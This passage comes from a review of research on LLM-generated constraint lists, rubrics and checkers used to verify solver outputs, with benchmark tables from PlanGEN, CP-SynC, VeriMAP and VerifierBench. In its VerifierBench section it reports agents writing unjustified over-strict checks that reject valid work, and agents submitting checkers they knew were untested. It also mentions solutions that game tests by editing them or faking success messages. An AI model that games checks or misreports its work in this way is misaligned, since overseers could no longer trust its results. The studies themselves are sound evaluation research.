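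| Competition mathematics | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.13% | 59.90% | 64.10% |
| Competition physics | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28.35% | 31.78% | 31.28% |
| Competition physics | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.54% | 35.60% | 37.29% |
| GPQA (science) | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.20% | 56.60% | 59.60% |
| GPQA (science) | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.10% | 56.83% | 63.64% |
| GPQA (science) | GPT-4o | 47.98% | 40.40% | 49.40% |

With Gemini 1.5 Pro, best-of-N also beat the strongest alternative by about 6 points on meeting problems and 7 points on questions about financial documents. Every version did poorly on the most complex meeting and trip problems.

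A single call is a weak baseline for a system that makes many, so Parmar and colleagues also tested a baseline in which the same model repeatedly reviews and revises its answer without a constraint list. On the mathematics problems, this baseline used as many calls as best-of-N and scored 50.68%, so 18 of the 21 points that best-of-N gained over a single call did not require constraints. On GPQA, the baseline scored about 59%, above best-of-N and almost level with the version that uses the selection agent. The GPQA set they used has only 198 questions, so one percentage point is about two questions.

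The evidence for constraint checking seems stronger on the calendar problems. All four versions of PlanGEN beat the self-revising baseline by roughly 10 points, a plausible gain for a task that consists almost entirely of explicit constraints. But the baseline revises one answer, whereas PlanGEN's best-of-N version chooses among five, so the two still differ in search method as well as in constraint checking.

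The February 2025 version of the paper does not test the verification agent without the constraint list. Its closest experiment adds the selection agent to a system that already has the verification agent, which raised the calendar score from 56.1% to 59.3% and the trip score from 35.44% to 41.17%. This measures the value of choosing a search method, not of checking constraints. Parmar and colleagues report the same headline gains in the abstract of the conference version, published in November 2025.

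RunAgent's trial comes closer to isolating the effect of constraint checking, because Srivastava and colleagues switched off only the checks. On the 1,000 calendar problems, accuracy was 75.4% without the checks and 81.1% with them. GPT-4o, the model inside RunAgent, scored 58.3% by itself. The checks account for about a quarter of RunAgent's gain over GPT-4o alone, and the rest comes from features such as carrying out the plan one step at a time and running code for the calculations.

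The constraint checks may not account for even the full 5.7 points. RunAgent repeats a step when it violates a constraint, so switching off the checks also removes those repeats. Testing a version that repeats steps equally often, regardless of violations, would show how much the repeats contribute. The scoring adds some uncertainty too, because answers had to match the stored answer. Srivastava and colleagues report a recount of valid answers that didn't match, but only for the full system. They also tested RunAgent on university mathematics problems, where it beat GPT-4o by 7 to 12 points, but they gave no results on those problems for a version without the checks.

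### Selecting by a flawed score

Best-of-N lowered accuracy on GPQA for two of the three models. GPT-4o fell from 47.98% to 40.40%, which is 15 fewer correct answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 60.10% to 56.83%.

The score itself may be the problem, because best-of-N is very sensitive to wrong plans that score well. If 5% of a model's plans are wrong but score higher than any correct plan, the chance that at least one of them appears is 23% among five candidates and 64% among twenty. A larger search then makes the result worse, even if the score is sensible for most plans.

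Another possible explanation is that, on science and mathematics questions, PlanGEN's verification agent scores a plan for solving the problem before there is an answer to check. The model can still make mistakes when it carries out the winning plan. Planning first may itself reduce accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues found that GPT-4o's calendar accuracy dropped from 58.3% to 46.9% when it had to follow a written plan. The average accuracy of the five individual candidates would help distinguish the two explanations, but Parmar and colleagues do not report it.

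They did vary the number of candidates, using Gemini 1.5 Pro on the competition problems:

| Candidates | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53.26% | 32.63% |
| 10 | 54.90% | 31.36% |
| 20 | 53.22% | 29.38% |

Chance could easily explain the fall in physics, which is about eight problems out of 236. Parmar and colleagues' results for five candidates vary by two problems, from 31.78% in one table to 32.63% in another. The lack of a rise is more telling. With a reliable checker, going from five candidates to twenty should clearly improve accuracy, because the solver has fifteen more chances to get each problem right.

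PlanGEN's scores carry some information about whether an answer is correct. In Parmar and colleagues' test, a difference this large between the scores of correct and wrong answers would occur by chance only about three times in a billion. But with about 1,100 samples, even a modest relationship can produce such a result.

The published statistics allow a rough estimate of how well the score separates correct attempts from wrong ones. The test compares every correct attempt with every wrong one. If the samples were the 922 finance questions and 198 science questions, answered at about the published accuracies, there would be about 400 correct attempts and 720 wrong ones, giving 288,000 pairs. The published test statistic of 116,128 would then mean that the correct attempt had the higher score in about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% for a score unrelated to correctness. This is weaker than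 the paper's description of a "clear separation" between successes and failures suggests.

The samples also come from different problems. A judge that gave high scores to easy problems and low scores to hard ones would produce the same pattern, but it wouldn't help Best-of-N choose among five plans for one problem. The pooled figures can't show whether PlanGEN's score can rank plans for the same problem.

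### General and problem-specific criteria

*RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that best isolates the effect of the criteria's content. In its tasks, a model writes a short program that calls several software tools, for example to plan a journey, and the system may run the program only once. Before the run, a model reads the task and the tools' documentation and writes a rubric for checking whether the program chooses the right tools, calls them correctly, takes its values from legitimate sources and returns the right kind of output. A judge marks each item as a pass or fail and gives a score from 1 to 10. The solver then revises the program for up to five rounds, stopping early if the program scores 10.

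In one example, the program tries to exclude hotels with a pool by passing "-pool" as a preference. The tool doesn't support this, but the program would run without an error and return the wrong hotels. The judge catches the mistake by comparing the call with the rubric, and suggests removing hotels with a pool from the results afterwards.

The researchers compared this with other ways of using extra attempts, running each method ten times on each of seven models:

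| Method | Guided by | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | – | 62% |
| Best of five | The model's own rating | 62% |
| Best of five | The same criteria for every task | 68% |
| Best of five | Criteria written for the task | 69% |
| Repair | Free-form criticism | 64% |
| Repair | The result of running the program | 74% |
| Repair | The same criteria for every task | 78% |
| Repair | Criteria written for the task | 86% |

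The last two rows use the same repair loop, pass-or-fail format and limit on rounds, so writing criteria for the particular task seems to add about 8 points. It helped on all seven models. Having a list of criteria at all adds more, since repair with general criteria beat repair with free-form criticism by 14 points. Extra attempts explain little of this improvement, because free-form criticism also had up to five rounds and gained only 2 points over a single attempt.

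Criteria written for the task made almost no difference to selection, which needs a score that ranks all the candidates correctly. LeVine and colleagues argue that repair depends less on the score, because the solver can use a failed item as an instruction, and the score matters mainly when it reaches 10 and ends the loop.

Their results for Gemma 4 26B, a small model, fit this account. The middling scores it gave were unreliable, but 87% of the programs it scored 10 in the repair loop were correct. A correct program from the loop outscored a wrong one about 80% of the time, compared with 70% for programs generated independently, as in best-of-N.

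A judge might also approve mistakes made by its own model. To test this, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was used to judge programs by GPT-4.1. The success rate was 86.1%, compared with 85.2% when GPT-4.1 judged its own programs, so self-approval does not explain the gain.

Constraint checking improves accuracy more when there is more to check. In travel planning, where each call uses the results of earlier ones, it raised the accuracy of the four OpenAI models by 41 to 48 points over a single attempt. The gain was close to zero for those models on a trading task that is mostly arithmetic, and on a separate benchmark where most tasks need only one call.

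The benefit also depends on the quality of the tool documentation. With GPT-4o and accurate documentation, RubricRefine raised the success rate from 71.3% for a single attempt to 83.1%. When the researchers cut the last quarter of each tool's description, the success rate fell to 37.7% for a single attempt and 59.2% for RubricRefine. When they instead replaced the names of the tools' inputs with wrong ones, RubricRefine did worse than a single attempt, scoring 42.1% compared with 60.0%. The rubric included the wrong names as requirements, so the repair loop rewrote correct calls to meet them.

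The trial shows that the content of the criteria can matter when the number of attempts is roughly constant. It does not directly test a constraint agent that reads only a problem statement, because the criteria come from tool documentation as well as the task.

### Letting the solver dispute a check

Repair goes wrong when a solver obeys a faulty check. Song and Cohen (2026), in *CP-SynC*, tested a system in which the solver may refuse. It translates problems described in English into MiniZinc, a language for writing constraint problems, and a conventional solver then finds the solution. If the translation leaves out a requirement, the solver may solve the wrong problem perfectly, so the system needs a separate check against the original description. It works as follows:

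1. Three modelling agents each write a MiniZinc translation, called a model.
2. Three validation agents each derive the constraints from the problem description and write a Python checker. They don't see the translations, so they can't copy their mistakes.
3. Each translation must compile, yield a solution and present it in the required format. If it fails, the modelling agent receives the error message and repairs it.
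4. The three checkers test the solution. If most of them reject it, the modelling agent reads their feedback and code, and either revises the translation or rejects the feedback as mistaken.
5. Three selection agents examine the translations, the checkers and the results, and vote for one translation or for none. If none wins, the system can start again with a reworded problem.

Song and Cohen removed parts of the system and measured accuracy on 100 problems, averaged over three runs. For versions that produce three translations, they also recorded how often at least one was right, which is the highest accuracy any selection method could reach.

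| Version | Qwen3-Next accuracy | Qwen3-Next, at least one right | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation, no repair | 47.7% | – | 22.0% | – |
| One translation, up to four repairs | 69.0% | – | 41.3% | – |
| Three translations, majority vote | 78.0% | 86.3% | 64.3% | 70.0% |
| Three translations, checkers obeyed | 77.7% | 83.7% | 63.7% | 66.0% |
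| Three translations, selection agents, no checkers | 78.7% | 84.3% | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| Full system | 82.3% | 83.0% | 67.0% | 68.3% |

Repairs based on reliable errors, such as a translation that doesn't compile, raised accuracy by about 20 points for both models. Repairs based on the generated checkers slightly lowered accuracy. They also made it less likely that any of the three translations was right, which suggests that some of these repairs broke correct translations.

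The full system, which adds checkers that the agents can dispute, was more accurate than selection agents alone by 3.6 points for Qwen3-Next and 2.0 points for Gemini. These differences are small for a test of 100 problems, and the full system also makes more calls. Its agents can dispute a checker during both repair and selection, so the trial can't separate the effects of disputes at each stage.

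With Qwen3-Next, the checkers seem to have been more useful for choosing a translation than for repairing one. The full system had at least one correct translation for 83.0% of problems, compared with 86.3% for a simple majority vote. But when it had a correct translation, it almost always chose one, whereas the majority vote failed to do so in about one in ten cases.

An appendix to the paper measures how often the checks are wrong. Song and Cohen had five models write three checkers for each problem, and ran them on the benchmark's reference solutions, which are correct. They also asked each model to criticise the reference translation directly:

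| Model | Correct solutions its checkers rejected | Correct translations its criticism rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.7% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 25.3% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26.0% | 72.0% |

Written checkers were more reliable than free-form criticism for every model, although the two columns measure slightly different tasks. If three independent checkers each reject 25% of correct solutions, their majority vote would still reject about 16%. If 78% of translations are correct, as with Qwen3-Next's majority vote, about one in eight of all translations would be sent back for repair despite being correct. The study measures how often the checkers reject correct solutions but not how often they accept wrong ones, so it doesn't show how much they help.

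Repair can also stall even when the feedback is sound, because a model may keep making the same mistake. Song and Cohen gave the system a budget of 64 calls and compared repairing one translation many times with starting over after every four repairs. With Gemini, repeated repair levelled off at about 52% accuracy, while starting over reached about 66%. Qwen3-Next gained much less from starting over.

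### Retries and the errors that survive them

Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP, which writes its checks before the work begins, with a version with a general judge that can trigger retries and new plans. They also ran both versions in a single pass, in which, according to the paper's appendix, a failed check triggers neither a retry nor a new plan. The gain in accuracy from the single pass to the full version should therefore show how much acting on the verdicts helps.

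| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 alone, with tools | General judge, one pass | General judge, full | VeriMAP, one pass | VeriMAP, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (news questions) | 68.40% | 73.20% | 77.60% | 75.40% | 78.20% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.24% | 86.50% | 88.96% | 91.22% | 93.92% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (programming) | 36.49% | 28.38% | 28.38% | 31.08% | 40.54% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.80% | 82.00% | 87.00% | 89.20% | 93.60% |
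| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.80% | 23.60% | 29.00% | 32.00% | 41.20% |

VeriMAP scores highest on every benchmark, but sometimes only barely above GPT-4.1 alone. On Olympiads, the margin is 0.4 points, or two problems out of 500. Matching GPT-4.1 is still a good result, because VeriMAP runs mostly on GPT-4o-mini.

VeriMAP beats the general judge by 12.2 points on Olympiads, but it already leads by 8.4 points in a single pass. That initial lead probably comes from better plans and a stricter output format, which VeriMAP's planner produces along with the checks. Acting on the verdicts then adds 9.2 points for VeriMAP and 5.4 for the general judge. On BigCodeBench-Hard, it adds 9.5 points for VeriMAP and none for the general judge, which seems to accept every program. On the news questions and school mathematics, the general judge gains slightly more than VeriMAP.

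VeriMAP also retries more than the general judge on the hard tasks, averaging 2.29 retries compared with 1.54 on Olympiads, and 2.28 compared with 1.11 on BigCodeBench-Hard. Better checks should trigger more retries when an answer is wrong, so the extra retries are partly how the checks help. But without a version of the general judge that retries equally often, we can't separate the effect of better checks from the effect of more attempts.

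The choice of planner also matters. With o3 writing the plans and checks, VeriMAP scored 68.4% on Olympiads, compared with 56.9% for the general judge. With Claude Sonnet 4 as planner, VeriMAP scored 64.6% on the news questions, lower than both the general judge (79.0%) and a version with no checks (74.2%).

Retries can't fix a wrong answer that passes every check. VeriMAP's false-acceptance rates appear to be shares of all problems. If so, every wrong answer left on GSM8K had passed all its checks, because the error rate and the false-acceptance rate are both 6.4%. The same would be true of about 97% of the remaining wrong answers to the news questions, but only 39% on BigCodeBench-Hard and 35% on HumanEval.

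This reading fits all but one of the published figures. The general judge's false-acceptance rate on HumanEval is 13.51%, although the version using that judge gets only 11.04% of the problems wrong. The two numbers may come from different runs, or one may be a mistake.

If this interpretation is right, more retries would not improve accuracy on GSM8K, and VeriMAP would need checks that catch different errors. On programming problems, many of the wrong answers had already failed a check, so the system could warn the user. But the warning would often be mistaken, because VeriMAP's false-rejection rate on HumanEval is 18.57%, about three times the share of problems it gets wrong.

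### Gains with stronger models

A stronger solver leaves fewer mistakes to correct. Song and Cohen compared CP-SynC with an earlier system that generates ten translations and has the model criticise its own work. CP-SynC scored 21.0 points higher with DeepSeek-V3, 18.7 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 14.3 with Qwen3-Next and 12.7 with GPT-4o. With Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the five models, it scored 2.0 points higher, because the earlier system already reached 84.3%.

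LeVine and colleagues found something similar when they removed parts of the rubric. Removing the rules on choosing tools lowered the success rate by 15.8 points for GPT-4.1-mini but only 1.2 points for GPT-4o, a drop that could be due to chance. Removing the rules on how to call the tools lowered it by 14.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 5.8 for GPT-4o. But the full method raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74% to 88%, so a capable model can also gain a lot when a task has many requirements that are easy to break without noticing.

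Calendar scheduling leaves less room for such gains, since GPT-5-mini alone already outscores RunAgent using GPT-4o with all its checks. None of the five trials tested the leading models of late 2026.

Those models will need more accurate checks than the ones in these trials. With the repair rates assumed earlier, a solver that is right 95% of the time benefits only if the checks reject fewer than about 5% of its correct solutions. In Song and Cohen's study, even the checkers written by Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 14.7% of correct solutions.

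## How generated constraints go wrong

A generated constraint can omit or distort a requirement of the problem, or add one the problem doesn't contain. It can also be too vague to test or irrelevant to correctness. These faults cause different errors and look different to the user.

| Fault | Example | Error it causes | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | The list leaves out one of Jerry's busy blocks | False acceptance | A plan that passes every check and then fails in use |
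| Distorted | The list merges two of Jerry's blocks into one | False rejection if the new version is stricter, false acceptance if it is looser | A good plan rejected for a reason that doesn't match the problem, or a bad plan accepted |
| Invented | "Sarah must watch the oven", when anyone could | False rejection | Feedback that demands something nobody asked for, or no acceptable solution at all |
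| Vague | "Allow enough time to travel" | Either | Verdicts that change from one judge or run to the next |
| Irrelevant | "The proof is concise" | False rejection if every check must pass, false acceptance if points for style offset a real error | Scores that follow presentation more than correctness |

A distortion can also have no visible effect, as with PlanGEN's averaged lifetimes, which made a threshold too lenient without changing the answer.

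One irrelevant requirement can cause both kinds of error. *RubricBench* (2026), which compares human-written and model-written rubrics, gives the example of a programming request to "handle all cases", which is impossible. The human rubric checks whether the response says so. The generated rubric checks for particular libraries and a complete implementation, so it accepts a response that only looks complete and rejects one that states its limits.

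### Which faults are most common

Small models often write vague criteria. *C2* (2026), a paper on training models to write rubrics, examined 80 rubrics from Qwen3-8B. About 34% relied on vague questions such as "Is it accurate?", 26% included irrelevant criteria and 21% omitted an important requirement. Training reduced vagueness the most, to 5%, while irrelevant criteria fell to 12.5% and omissions to 10%.

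When a model translates a written problem into input for a solver, the main problem is missing constraints. *ASTOR* (2026) compares several ways of doing this translation for optimisation problems, where the solver looks for the lowest cost or the highest profit. A missing constraint usually makes the result better than the problem allows, and an unnecessary one usually makes it worse. One method produced 47 results that were too good and 22 that were too poor, and the other methods also produced about twice as many that were too good. In travel planning, a missing constraint would lead to a trip that costs less than any real trip could. The benchmark can detect such errors because it has the correct optimum, but a traveller would have to notice that the price was implausible.

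Two other studies had similar findings. *SemOPT* (2026) traced 28 errors to the mathematical formulation of optimisation problems. Of these, 15 were in the constraints, which the paper attributes to requirements that the problems imply but don't state. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and found that most of Claude's faulty specifications were missing constraints. The benchmark's own reference specifications had a different fault in 15 problems, using "P and Q" where they needed "if P, then Q". With that mistake, "if the list is empty, return 0" becomes "the list is empty and the program returns 0", which no program can satisfy when the list isn't empty.

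Programs that judge other agents' work tend to be too strict instead, probably because they must accept correct solutions in any form, and by any method, that the problem permits. A solver's result always has the expected form, because the solver returns it in the variables that the formulation defines.

### VerifierBench

The most detailed evidence comes from *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It gave agents a task's instructions and environment, but no reference solution, and asked them to write a program that accepts every valid solution and rejects every invalid one. The agents could test their programs on their own solutions, but *VerifierBench* scored the finished programs on hidden cases.

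The benchmark contains 222 tasks drawn from six existing benchmarks. In some, an agent has to call software tools with the right inputs. In others, it has to change the records of a simulated shop or bank, or repair a real piece of software. The 4,993 hidden cases consist of:

- 222 reference solutions, one per task
- 1,344 valid variants, which differ from the reference in presentation or method
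- 2,629 ordinary mistakes, such as unfinished work or one wrong value
- 798 attacks, which try to trick the checker, for example by faking a success message

About 69% of the cases are invalid, so a program that rejected everything would be right 69% of the time. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers use normalised balanced accuracy. For each task, they calculate the percentage of valid solutions the checker accepts and the percentage of invalid ones it rejects. If *A* and *R* are the averages of these percentages over all tasks, the score is:

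*A* + *R* − 100

A perfect checker scores 100. One that always gives the same verdict scores 0, and random guessing scores 0 on average. A crash or a missing verdict gets no credit, so scores can fall below zero.

The researchers tested 19 models in the same harness, the software that runs a model and gives it tools. These eight include the extremes on each measure:

| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected | Normalised balanced accuracy |
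|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.4% | 83.3% | 35.7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 27.4% | 95.4% | 22.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

Every model's checkers were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. The checkers explicitly rejected most of the valid solutions that didn't pass, so crashes and missing programs don't explain the gap.

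The gap was much smaller on the tool-calling tasks, where the checkers accepted an average of 79.2% of valid solutions. They accepted 40.2% on software repairs and only 27.7% on tasks that change records. A tool call has few correct forms, whereas a programmer can fix a fault in many places and an agent can reach the same final record in many ways.

The harness also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 54.0 to 66.2 in Claude Code, the best result of any combination tested, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 52.9 to 26.2 in Codex. The harnesses differed in their prompts, tools and reasoning settings, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered.

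### Checkers that reject everything

These averages don't show how unevenly false rejections were spread across checkers. For the nine models for which Yin and colleagues had case-by-case records, 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections came from checkers that rejected every case for their task. Such a checker scores 100% for rejecting invalid solutions even though it can't tell them from valid ones.

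A separate set of checkers written by GPT-6 Astra shows how much this affects the averages. In one run, the checkers accepted 64.0% of valid solutions and rejected 95.0% of invalid ones, but 75 of the 222 checkers rejected everything. The other 147 accepted about 97% of valid solutions and rejected about 92% of invalid ones. The 75 were useless as checkers, but they raised the overall rejection rate for invalid solutions.

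A high rejection rate can therefore be misleading on its own. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro's checkers rejected slightly more invalid solutions than GPT-6 Astra's but accepted fewer than half as many valid ones. Resistance to attacks can also be misleading. On software repairs, GPT-5.1's checkers accepted none of the attacks, but also none of the valid repairs.

Such a checker rejects every solution, so its user can't tell from the results whether the checker is wrong or the solver can't do the task. A system that repairs rejected solutions will keep changing correct ones. If developers use the checker to select training examples, the selected data will contain no examples of that task.

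### Checks the task does not require

To find out why valid solutions failed, the researchers read the code of selected checkers and compared it with the instructions, tool definitions and rules. They call a check unjustified if none of these sources requires it and it rejects solutions that the sources permit. They found unjustified checks in 16 checkers, which covered 12 tasks and produced 119 false rejections.

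One banking task asks an agent to submit a credit-card application and record why the customer closed an account. To stop agents from making unrelated changes, GPT-6 Astra's checker listed the tools they could use and rejected any solution that used another. The list omitted a tool for looking up the customer's past disputes. The task permits this tool, which can't change the bank's records. All nine valid solutions used it, so the checker rejected them all for an "unrelated or unsupported mutation" (a change to the records).

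In a shopping task, a customer wants to remove three office items from an order and keep the hiking equipment. If the shop can't cancel part of an order, it should change the delivery address instead. The checker identified the order by looking for three office items, using a list of words that included "keyboard", "chair" and "headset" but not "headphones". The office items in the order were a mechanical keyboard, headphones and an office chair. The checker counted only two of them, so it treated the order as the wrong one and rejected all nine valid solutions.

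The third case concerns a repair to Django, a widely used framework for building websites. An invalid repair could pass by changing the tests, so GPT-6 Astra's checker banned changes to several files that can affect how tests run. It also banned changes to any file named `__init__.py`, but in Python such files can contain ordinary program code. All four valid repairs changed one, so the checker rejected them without running them.

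The same model wrote a better checker for this repair in a different harness. That version confirmed that the test files were unchanged, then ran the repaired program to see if it worked. It accepted all four valid repairs and rejected all ten invalid ones. The stricter version also rejected the ten invalid repairs, but its ban on `__init__.py` made it reject the four valid ones too. Two checkers for Matplotlib, a library for drawing graphs, made a similar mistake by excluding a folder that contains the code for three-dimensional plots.

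The agent began each of these checks with a reasonable aim, such as protecting the tests or finding the right order, but turned it into a narrower rule that was easier to program. A reader can spot the problem by comparing the rule with the task's wording, which doesn't forbid a change to `__init__.py`.

### Why the agents' own tests missed the errors

The agents tested their checkers, but for eight of the 16, the tests used only solutions that the unjustified check already allowed. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. In the Django case, the agent's sample repair changed `query.py`, which was not on the banned list. The checker correctly accepted this repair and rejected a wrong one and an empty one. More sample repairs to `query.py` would have given the same result.

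More invalid samples would not have helped either. The checker rejects a wrong repair that changes `__init__.py`, as expected, so the test can't show that the reason for the rejection was wrong. Only a correct repair that changes `__init__.py` would reveal the mistake, and an agent that treats such changes as forbidden has no reason to write one.

The other eight checkers, including the ones for the dispute tool and the headphones, never accepted a valid sample during testing. The agents acknowledged this in their final messages and submitted the checkers anyway. In the banking case, the agent had used up its 20 allowed runs in the task's environment, so it couldn't complete the test. Its sample solution also left out the dispute tool, so even a completed test would have missed the error.

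Asking the model to reason for longer made this shortage worse. With the common harness, GPT-6 Astra exceeded the allowance on 4 of 127 tasks at low effort and on 77 at high effort, while its overall score rose by only half a point.

A checker that passes its tests can be worse than an untested one. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote two checkers, in different harnesses, for a task that involved cancelling bookings. The first passed all its tests, and the second's test couldn't run. The first checker required the text of each tool call to be in a particular data format, although the instructions did not. Its tests supplied the calls in another field, so they never exercised that requirement. The first checker rejected all seven valid solutions, while the second accepted all seven.

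### How far these results extend

Yin and colleagues chose the 16 checkers to explain failures they had already seen, and all 16 came from GPT-6 Astra, so these checkers can't show how common each mistake is. They generated each checker in the main comparison only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. The scores also depend on constructed test cases and reference checkers, which passed an audit but could still contain errors. The study did not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models in December 2026.

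The agents also wrote code directly, without first listing the constraints in words. The headphones error might have happened even with a correct list, since "the order contains three office items" is a reasonable constraint and the mistake is in how the program defines an office item. The ban on `__init__.py` would be wrong whether written in words or in code. VerifierBench measures wrong constraints and wrong code together, so it doesn't give an error rate for constraint lists alone.

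A second study also found that generated checkers are too strict. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps agents write checkers. The system tells agents what evidence the checker will receive, gives them a library of rules for fields such as banking, and sets out principles for writing checks, including making each check as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the finished checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The two studies share several researchers and some benchmarks, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

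The paper's most useful result for constraint agents comes from removing the principles. The researchers scored how well the checkers agreed with the official verdicts, with 1 being perfect agreement and 0 being chance. On customer-service tasks, the full system scored 0.79 and an ordinary coding agent scored 0.56. With the extra information but not the principles, the agent scored only 0.25, because it wrote more checks and rejected correct solutions more often. An instruction to find every possible constraint, like the one in PlanGEN's prompt, may also lead an agent to reject correct solutions.

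Extra information can also correct a check that is too strict. An ordinary checker rejected a valid airline booking with one free bag. With access to the library, the agent found a rule that linked the baggage allowance to the passenger's membership, and the new checker accepted the booking.

### When both models misread the problem

The agents' tests failed because one model made the same assumption twice. A solver and a constraint agent can also make the same mistake. If both overlook the requirement that an email address have a full stop after the "@", "a.b@com" passes. As with an omitted constraint, the error may go unnoticed until someone uses the answer.

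Suppose each model misreads 10% of problems. If their mistakes are independent, both misread 1% of problems. If they misread the same ones, both misread 10%, and the constraint agent offers no protection against misreading. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for cases in between. If the models' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, both err with probability:

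*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each model has a 10% error rate, both err on 1% + 9% × ρ of problems, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.3 gives 3.7%, almost four times the rate for independent errors. Not all of these cases lead to a false acceptance, because the two models can misread a problem in different ways, and the constraint agent may then reject the answer.

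Models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Agreement was higher between more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which would produce agreement even between models that work differently, but shared errors affect a checker the same way whatever their cause.

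Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) give an example of shared mistakes in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program, and the programs often failed on the same inputs. For the new version, they had coding agents write the program, using 23 models and three programming languages, then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that passed an initial test. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent.

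Many of the failures came from the same geometric mistake. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. For the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest containing circle has a radius of 1, but the circle through all three has a radius of about 5. If the given radius is 2, the right answer is yes, but these programs return no. A constraint agent that made the same mistake would accept the wrong answer.

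### Using a different model as the constraint agent

The simplest arrangement is to run one model twice with different prompts, as PlanGEN does. This separates the two tasks, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a paper on checking software written by agents, points out that two copies of a model have the same training and may make the same misreadings. The separation is even weaker if the second agent can see the first one's work or reasoning.

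Changing the prompt style seems to do little to make failures more independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, using three styles of prompt, and let groups of programs vote on the output. Voting among five programs from the same model achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% for programs from different models. Mixing prompt styles made little difference, with 44% for mixed styles and 42% for one. But all three styles asked for a solution, and asking for a list of constraints is a bigger change than asking for a solution in another style.

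Ron and colleagues also found some benefit from using different coding agents. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs from different agents (55%). Even with different agents, then, in more than half of the pairs neither program succeeded where the other failed.

Other studies test models as judges, which is closer to checking a solution. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had models judge their own answers, those of related models and those of unrelated models. Judging improved accuracy most when the models were unrelated and least when a model judged itself. Models that were good at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or related models. This may be partly because the errors a strong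 model still makes are harder for any judge to spot. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, allowed for this by giving every judge the same wrong answers from six models without showing which model wrote each one. Judges were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

Gorbett and colleagues are less encouraging. They measured how often pairs of models accept the same false statement, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The reason is in the formula, where the error rates matter as well as the correlation. Their correlations can be used to compare four possible constraint agents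 for a solver that misreads 10% of problems:

| Constraint agent | Problems it misreads | Correlation with the solver | Problems both misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Different family, less accurate | 15% | 0.26 | 4.3% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |

A different model therefore helps if it reads problems about as well as the solver does. A weaker model can cancel the benefit, and a more accurate model from the same family may be better. The table is only a guide, because the correlations come from judging short statements. None of these studies measured how often a solver and a constraint agent misread the same problem.

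Even an accurate and unrelated model can't resolve an ambiguity in the problem. Ron and colleagues traced some of their programs' failures to a specification that was ambiguous about how to measure an angle. The request for a 12-day trip to Budapest, Reykjavik, Milan and Porto is similarly ambiguous about how to count a day spent in two cities. If both models count it in a way the traveller didn't intend, the plan will still pass.

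## Testing a constraint set before relying on it

The agents in VerifierBench tested their checkers mostly on solutions that could not expose the mistakes. A useful test is one that a faulty constraint set would fail. Yin and colleagues suggest changing something in the solution that the task leaves open and checking that the solution still passes, then breaking one requirement and checking that it fails. They have not measured how much this helps.

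### An audit in six steps

These suggestions, together with the audit that Yin and colleagues ran on their own benchmark, lead to a procedure that anyone can apply to a constraint set:

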